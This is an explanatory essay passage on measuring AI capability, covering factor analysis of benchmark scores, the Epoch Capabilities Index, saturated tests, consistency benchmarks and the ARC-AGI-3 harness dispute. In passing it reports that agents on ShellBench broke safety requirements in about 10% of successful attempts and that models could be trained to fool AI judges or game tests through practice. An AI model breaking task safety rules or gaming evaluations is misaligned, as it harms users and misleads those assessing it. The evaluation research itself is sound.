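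Another doubt is whether human tests reveal as much about machines as they do about people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why the theory has a general factor at the top and why a few tests can reveal a lot about a person. GPT-5 combines a perfect score in mathematics with no long-term memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. A machine's high scores on ten abilities are much weaker evidence about an eleventh than a person's would be.

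### Is any intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the comparison with people for another reason. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about and understanding what they see, and people mistake this range for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

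Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that no brain can be best at everything, but that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time and memory are always limited, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

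Both sides have a point, but much of the dispute is about the word "general". Almost all possible problems are patternless, and nobody needs them solved. People also get round their limits by making tools. Carlsen cannot beat a chess engine, but people wrote the engine, so humanity can solve a much wider range of problems than one unaided brain can. And if human intelligence is specialised, that specialisation covers physics, medicine and computer design. A machine with the same specialisation and more ability would be enough for Good's argument.

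Their practical claim, which is easier to test, is that with limited resources a system that concentrates on one task should beat a system that also has to do others, because tasks can compete for the model's capacity and cause negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold. They add that some broad models already send each query to a specialised subset of the model's weights.

Specialised models sometimes outperform general ones, as networks designed for single DNA tasks did against large pretrained networks. But concentrating on one task helps most when there is plenty of data for that task. When data for the target task is scarce, broader pretraining can help more, as it did for OpenAI's Python models. Most human jobs also involve many small tasks that nobody would build a separate system for. A model that sends queries to specialised parts is still general from the user's point of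 view, as long as it picks the right part.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. They don't say how to decide which tasks are useful. Their goal is in some ways more ambitious than the definitions they criticise, since a system could match a well-educated adult on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities without being able to surpass the best surgeons, physicists and AI researchers at their own work.

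## Measuring general capability across many tests

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and the same is true of people. Researchers have studied this pattern in language models using methods from psychology, and have usually found that a single factor accounts for most of the differences between the models' scores. They disagree about what the factor represents, because greater model size, newer training methods and practice on tests can each raise many scores at once.

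### Extracting a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general ability, *g*, explained why people's scores on very different mental tests were correlated. To see how researchers extract a common factor from test scores, suppose four models take tests in mathematics, coding and history.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
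| A | 20% | 40% | 20% | −1.8 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 60% | −0.8 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.3 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2.3 |

Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and coding and history have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. A method called principal component analysis first rescales each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a score of 80% becomes 1.34. It then finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out most, with the squares of the weights adding up to one:

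factor = 0.64 · mathematics + 0.54 · coding + 0.54 · history

Model D scores (0.64 + 0.54 + 0.54) × 1.34, or 2.3, on this factor. The factor accounts for 78% of the variation in the rescaled scores. Another 20% comes from the difference between coding and history, because A and C are better at coding and B is better at history.

Factor analysis is a related method that also allows for error:

score on a test = loading · factor + error

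The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. The error term matters because benchmarks contain wrongly marked answers and questions that some models saw in training, and a method without an error term treats the effects of both as ability (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

### One dominant factor in language models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had results on all five of his core tests, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond). One component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40 to 60% in people.

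Larger samples gave lower figures, but these were still higher than is usual in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed twelve tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten. Kearns also describes a 2024 analysis by Ruan and colleagues.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the largest factor |
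|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |

The studies used different methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The pattern also appears outside English. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explained 75% of the variation across eight tests in Danish.

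Ilić and Gignac found that a model with a single factor fitted their data poorly, but that adding a weaker second factor for knowledge, reading and writing gave a good fit. In an earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to Kearns, comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two, so the three factors partly overlapped.

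Krakauer removed the common factor and correlated what was left. Results on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still correlated (0.59), as were results on GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). He calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the factor makes each model's five remainders add up to about zero, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative average is not evidence of specialisation. The two pairs are more informative, though not very stable. The link between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 among models released up to March 2024 to 0.13 among those released in the following six months.

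The "fall" in Krakauer's title is his weakest finding. On four tests, the share of the largest component dropped from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after the first reasoning models. He takes this as a sign that models are specialising. But the last group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Several of the tests were also nearly too easy by then, and when every model scores around 95%, the remaining differences are largely noise.

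### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A common factor is hard to track over the years, because developers stop reporting old tests and early models never took the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the capability of each model. It borrows the idea from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who answered different questions. The expected score of a model with capability *C* on a test with difficulty *D* is

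expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α, the slope, measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can then be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as other models link their tests.

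On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. GPT-5 should then score 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%, and GPT-6 Astra 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. On an easier test with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, they should score 88% and 98%. The 17-point gap on the index therefore corresponds to a difference of about 39 percentage points on the harder test and about 10 on the easier one.

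The index has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so a model with 160 is not twice as capable as one with 80. The index reflects what post-training adds, unlike log-perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text.

The index is also based on the assumption that one number can describe a model. If a developer improves a model only at programming, its score will rise by an amount that depends on how many of the tests involve programming. A single number is a reasonable simplification as long as scores on most tests rise together, but a rising index is not independent evidence that they do.

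### Does a common factor mean general intelligence?

Krakauer distinguishes between *g* as a statistical summary of correlated scores and *g* as a single ability that causes the correlations. The studies of language models establish *g* in the first sense. The cause of the correlations is much less certain, and there are several possible explanations other than a single ability.

The dominant factor may instead be little more than a stand-in for model size. Kearns points out that methods designed for people leave out the number of weights, which has no human equivalent but strongly affects a model's results on most tests. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, with an allowance for error.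 When fitted to results from a public leaderboard of open models, it no longer produced the dominant factor, and it predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than a method based on scaling laws.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Ilić and Gignac found that it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. Even if size causes the factor, the factor is still real, because larger models are still better at mathematics, law and programming. But in that case it mainly reflects how much developers spent on each model, and gives no reason to expect that training a model further in mathematics would make it better at law.

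Progress over time has a similar effect. Newer models have better data and methods as well as more computation, so they tend to score higher than older ones on tests in almost any subject. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing only each model's distance above or below it. The main component still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%, so most of the common factor remains after accounting for release dates.

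Scores on different tests can also correlate without a single general ability behind them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will have about 25 skills in common, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no skill helps with any other. For language models, the correlation could come from the training text. A larger and better-chosen collection of web pages adds chemistry, law and programming all at once, so a model could improve in all three without its learning in one helping it in another.

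Practice with a test's format could also raise scores in all subjects together. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the model to have seen any of the test's questions. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40% of the questions in every subject. One has practised on multiple-choice questions with four options, so it guesses when it doesn't know and scores 40% + 60%/4 = 55%. The other often writes a paragraph that the marking program can't interpret, and scores 20%. The models would differ by 35 points in every subject, and a factor analysis would give the practised model a higher score for general ability. Giving all models the same practice before comparing them would reduce the problem.

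Format alone cannot explain the common factor in Krakauer's data, because his five tests include multiple-choice questions, numerical answers and working programs. But developers know which tests their customers and rivals look at, and can train for each format separately. In most studies of human intelligence, by contrast, the people taking the tests have not spent months preparing for them.

Finally, the factor depends on which models are tested. If model D, which is best at everything, is left out of the four-model example, the correlation between coding and history changes from 0.4 to −0.5. The largest component then explains 50% of the variation instead of 78%, and a second component explains just as much. Removing one model therefore changes whether the results suggest one general ability or two competing ones. Real samples are bigger, but they usually mix weak old models with strong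 new ones, which favours a general factor.

The best reply to these objections is that the factor is useful whatever causes it. Ruan and colleagues used components extracted from seven tests to predict how models would do on more complex tasks, including some abilities that other researchers had thought would appear unpredictably. Someone who knows a new model's results on a few good tests can make a fair guess about its results on many others. But this works best for tests like those already in the collection, and a common factor based on written questions is little help in predicting how well a model would run a laboratory.

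Ilić and Gignac suggest calling what they measured general achievement instead of general intelligence. That term fits the evidence better, because what they measured resembled the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated, and they found little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A common factor can show that a model is broadly capable, but not that its abilities transfer between fields.

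### Matching abilities to demands

A single score also can't show which tasks a model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) gives the example of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its average of 79.8% on a mathematics contest doesn't show whether it will solve a particular problem, even a very easy one.

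They proposed 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is, which helps to detect memorised answers, and how much work it requires. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description of each level. For instance, a puzzle might ask where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

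Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, and checked a sample of its ratings against people's. They then tested 15 models on the questions. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand and summarised the curve as an ability score on the same scale. Unlike a factor score, this score does not depend on which other models took the test.

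Their illustration uses four scales. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0).

| Scale | Model's ability | Question's demand | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | 2 | 4 | No |
| Third | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Averages would suggest success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. The profile also implies that raising the second ability, or making the question demand less of it, would help, while raising the third ability would not.

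Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to estimate a model's chance of answering each question correctly, using the question's demand levels and how hard its answer is to guess. The program predicted success better than methods that used the questions' text. Its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data, where general scales should be most useful. This supports the profiles more strongly than a good fit to familiar tests would.

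The profiles also separate two kinds of progress that a single factor combines. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training models to write out their reasoning improved their quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, their understanding of people's minds. Two models with similar overall scores could therefore have reached them in different ways and suit different work.

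The 18 scales come from human ideas about human abilities, so a model may fail for reasons that fit none of them. The language model that rates the questions may share blind spots with the models it helps to assess. The 15 models were from the early period of reasoning models, and the questions involved single answers to written prompts, so the same profiles may not predict how a current agent performs on a project lasting several days.

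### When tests become too easy

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The usual remedy is to write harder tests, but this is slow and expensive. The paper examines whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how it would do on hard ones.

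The researchers used tests of science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They called a question saturated if the three best models of the previous six months had all answered it correctly. They gave a language model two correct solutions to a saturated question, including any visible reasoning and tool use, and asked it which came from the more capable model. They used many such choices to estimate each new model's ability, then compared the estimate with the model's results on harder questions.

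The average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone (1.37). This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because every model had full marks on the questions supplied, so the simpler method gave each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if there had been no progress. Still, the judge extracted information that the scores lacked, and other ways of analysing the solutions did less well.

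Solutions from coding and cybersecurity also predicted ability in mathematics and science, with errors between 0.08 and 0.31. That was roughly as good as using solutions from those fields themselves. The reverse did not work:

| Solutions from | Ability predicted | Error | Error using the field's own solutions | Error assuming no progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Coding | 2.52 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
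| Science | Coding | 1.59 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Mathematics | Cybersecurity | 1.16 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| Science | Cybersecurity | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1.39 |

Solutions from different fields varied in how well they predicted the other results, so a single ability probably didn't determine all four. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the coding and cybersecurity tasks required models to act as agents. An agent has to reason, as in mathematics, but it also has to use tools and respond to what happens, and a mathematics solution gives little evidence of either.

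There are simpler explanations, though. Predictions from mathematics and science were less reliable even within their own fields, so solutions in those fields may be poorer evidence. The paper also warns that subject matter might explain the difference, since it did not compare agent tasks with ordinary questions in the same field. The result concerns only prediction, and does not show that training a model to code would make it better at science.

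The judges can also be misled. In early 2025 they badly underestimated the first reasoning models in mathematics, because they had experience only with models that worked differently. In one physics example, the judge preferred the more capable model's answer for its explicit derivation and overlooked a mistake in it. A developer could presumably exploit this by training a model to write impressive derivations, so the method would need further checks before anyone used it to decide whether a model was safe to release.

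### Repeating simple tasks

Most tests give a model one attempt, or count a success if any of several attempts is right. Neither method measures whether the model gets the same thing right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models for this consistency on a Google DeepMind benchmark. It has 544 simple questions about text and pictures, in groups of four related versions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

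The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly with one attempt, and with repeated attempts they could solve every group. But when a model had to be right on every repeat and every version, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model solved at least once and what it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The failures came mostly from inconsistency, since the models could usually find the right answer.

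Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often misread the picture at the start. Reporting only a model's overall capability would hide this weakness.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant progress over the following six months. Some of that progress may be chance rather than real improvement, because a model that failed a question by bad luck will often pass it the next time.

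Even so, small error rates add up over the steps of a long task, and agents are less consistent than models answering single questions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* summarises a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. Researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement.

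The harness also affected the ranking. GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but worse in Claude Code, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. That difference of about 18 points is larger than many benchmark differences between models. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and a comparison between two models may not hold when a user runs them in different software.

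## Testing how well systems learn something new

Most benchmarks measure what a system can already do, regardless of how much training it needed. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of puzzles to test this. The latest version of his benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. The best models scored below 1% on it in March 2026 and nearly 100% by September, although the size of the rise depends on how the software around a model handles its memory.

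### Skill and what it cost to acquire

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is the data or practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from that experience. For a single task, the core of his formula is the ratio

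generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks and many possible courses of training.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game and become equally good at it. Both start with knowledge worth 50 practice games, but one then needs 50 games of practice and the other needs 5 million. They would get the same score on a test of playing strength, even though the first is about 50,000 times as efficient when starting knowledge and practice are added together (5,000,050 / 100).

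Chollet discounts skill that comes from training data because a developer can always increase it by adding more data. With unlimited data, or a solution programmed by hand, a system can become highly skilled at one task and still be unable to do anything else. For example, a table listing the best move in every position of a game would play perfectly, but it could not adapt if the rules changed.

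Chollet expresses the quantities in his definition as lengths of the shortest possible programs, so his measure is as impractical as Legg and Hutter's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it treats efficient learning as one sign of it. Efficiency matters most for work where training data is scarce, and matters little to someone who just wants a contract translated.

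### Coloured grids

Chollet's original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. Each gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one public puzzle, winding green lines cross a black grid. In the output, every black area that the green encloses has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in the border stay black. Most people see the rule in seconds. The puzzles require some grasp of objects and simple geometry, but no language or specialised knowledge.

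The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that performance stayed below 20% until 2024. Using larger language models hardly helped. Scores rose when systems began to adapt while working on a puzzle, either by training briefly on its examples or by reasoning at length, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did.

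ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the original puzzle format but used rules with several steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, people take about 300 seconds on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 on each of the originals. The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on the original set.

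The foundation thinks that practice accounts for part of this progress. It keeps the test puzzles secret, but a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. The secret puzzles would then resemble ones the model had already practised on. In one recorded attempt, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. This shows that the model had learned the puzzles' format, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

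### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win, and has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

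The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. To check that two games were different, the designers looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

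The score for a level depends on how many actions a person and the system each needed to complete it:

*S* = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to system actions heavily penalizes trying every key until something works. A system that takes fewer actions than the human figure can get extra credit, up to a limit.

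Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The foundation also stops a system that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% on that level, but a system that would eventually have finished the level also loses the chance to attempt later ones.

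Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the statement that people can solve all the games does not mean that most people can solve each one. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person achieves.

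*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this scoring counts only actions in the game, however much computation happens between them. A model can write pages of reasoning before pressing a key, while the human testers typically tried nine games in 90 minutes. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, but not how much effort the player puts into using it.

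### From below 1% to 100%

Within months, the leading systems made three years' worth of progress, going from very low scores to nearly perfect ones. The table shows scores on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. The figures from October and November come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name a harness for each score.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
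| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

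The last four scores are probably not comparable with those from July, since the same list shows GPT-6 with its higher result. Opus 5 might also have done better with more time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one setting for how long the model reasons, and that this setting was below the maximum.

Smaller models have not kept up. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on the games. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Evidently, a model that can work out a rule from finished examples can't necessarily discover one through experiment, even though both tests use coloured grids and similar basic concepts. These models may have been trained far more on puzzles than on games, or they may lose track during a long game.

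### The dispute over the harness

A harness can contain the solution to a game, so the foundation at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

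The paper presents this as the difference between familiar and unfamiliar games, though TR87 is not one of the three games it names as the designers' targets. The result clearly shows that a harness can make a model look excellent at one game without helping it at another. The foundation later built a harness with as much human guidance as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

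In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders object that the official harness held models back in two ways. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

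Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old material, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. Unlike the Duke harness, neither setting gives the model information about how to play.

The foundation replied that it uses the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, it is still disputed whether the official test used an older type of interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface.

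In September the foundation began reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
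| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with the maximum in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this gap and notes that news reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness.

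TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. In the same kind of minimal harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones. Better memory management raised both models' scores, but it cannot explain why Astra did so much better than Sol in both setups.

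Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another criticism from independent researchers, that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. For the games, the foundation's description of the adapter does not support this criticism, because the adapter manages memory and does not supply strategies.

Whether such memory management should count depends partly on what the test is for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its previous contest, listed memory among the abilities that the games would require, so a harness that handles memory supplies part of what is being tested. But the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. Results with the adapter are closer to what a customer would get, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

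### Learning or practice?

Astra appears to learn the games as it plays. In the notes it carried forward, it invented a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans. One entry gives the turn number and the player's position, followed by "empty, facing west". In a more elaborate harness where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, added separate programs for combat and moving guards as it met them, and compared its predictions with what happened. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent built around the same idea, which writes the rules of an unknown environment as a program.

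With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it does understand, needs about as few actions as a person. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

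The models may also have improved at reading the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits scores on the games more than planning does. The foundation's paper had concluded the opposite because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness, even though it received the same kind of grids as without it. That evidence is not decisive, because a good strategy can also help a model find what matters in a grid. If perception was the main obstacle, some of the rise in scores since March reflects better perception rather than better learning.

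Practice is harder to rule out. A developer could generate thousands of games with the same grid, colours and controls and train a model on them, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The hidden games would still have new rules, but the model would have learned how such games usually work and which experiments are informative. People also bring experience of video games to the test, but a model that had practised on a million imitations would owe much of its skill to the amount of training data, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

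Outsiders cannot compare Astra with a copy that never trained on games of this type. Testing Astra on a later set of games with a different interface would help somewhat, because a model that had mainly learned the format should do much worse on them.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Few jobs are like that. A new employee may not find out for months whether a decision was right, and the goal can change in the meantime.

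The 99.9% run was also expensive. It cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it covered each of the 55 games once. The foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Prices for running models may fall quickly, so this is a weak objection to what the technology can do, but it shows that a system can use few actions and still be expensive to run.

### Other unfamiliar games

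Researchers have long used games to test general learning. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and colleagues showed in 2018 that agents trained with reinforcement learning often learned particular levels of a game and failed on new ones. Training on a constant supply of computer-generated levels helped in some games, though mostly with levels of the same type. The agents gained skill through experience, but one could play thousands of rounds without learning what a person would call the rules.

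Togelius and colleagues later tested language models on arcade-style games in *GVGAI-LLM* (2025). Researchers can quickly create new games and levels using a description language, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. The models received each scene as a grid of text characters and had no practice at the games. They made basic mistakes about where things were and what an action would do. More structured prompts helped a little, but the games remained far from solved.

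Models have since become much better at games. Bigio and Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only screen images, and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Its training text could not have contained a guide to that game, but probably contained many for the original Slay the Spire, so this was fairly near transfer. OpenAI also chose which successes to mention, and there is no record of failures. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence because the foundation chose the games and reported results on all of them. Repeating Togelius and colleagues' test with newly generated games would show whether the improvement extends to games the foundation did not design.

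### How much data people need

An adult who tries one of these games for the first time has learned from far fewer words than a large language model has. A child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while developers train large language models on more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 100,000 times as many.

Since 2023, researchers have run the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to see how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train their models on 100 million words or, in a harder version, 10 million, including transcribed speech and children's books. The best models in the first contest did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Presenting the text in order of difficulty, roughly as children encounter it, mostly did not help.

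This does not mean that models can now learn as efficiently as children. The contest mainly tests grammar and fairly simple understanding, where extra data helps least, and no model of this kind can write software or discuss medicine. The winning models were also trained on the same small collection of text many times. In the 2024 contest, performance was closely related to how much computation entrants used, so some of the saving in data required more training.

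A second line of research trains models on what a child sees and hears. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that they had trained a small network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their method resembled CLIP's but used words spoken near the child instead of captions. Given a word and four images from the same recordings, the network picked the matching image 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%.

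A neural network with a simple learning method can connect common words such as "ball" with what they refer to, using recordings of only about 1% of one child's waking hours. But the network did much worse with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, and it received written transcripts, whereas a child has to pick out words from continuous sound. It also learned only individual words, not how to hold a conversation.

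Researchers disagree about how to compare children with large language models, including what to count. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes over that time, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. But successive moments look almost identical, so the number of bytes greatly overstates how much new information the child receives. Blind children also learn to speak, so learning language does not depend on all this visual data.

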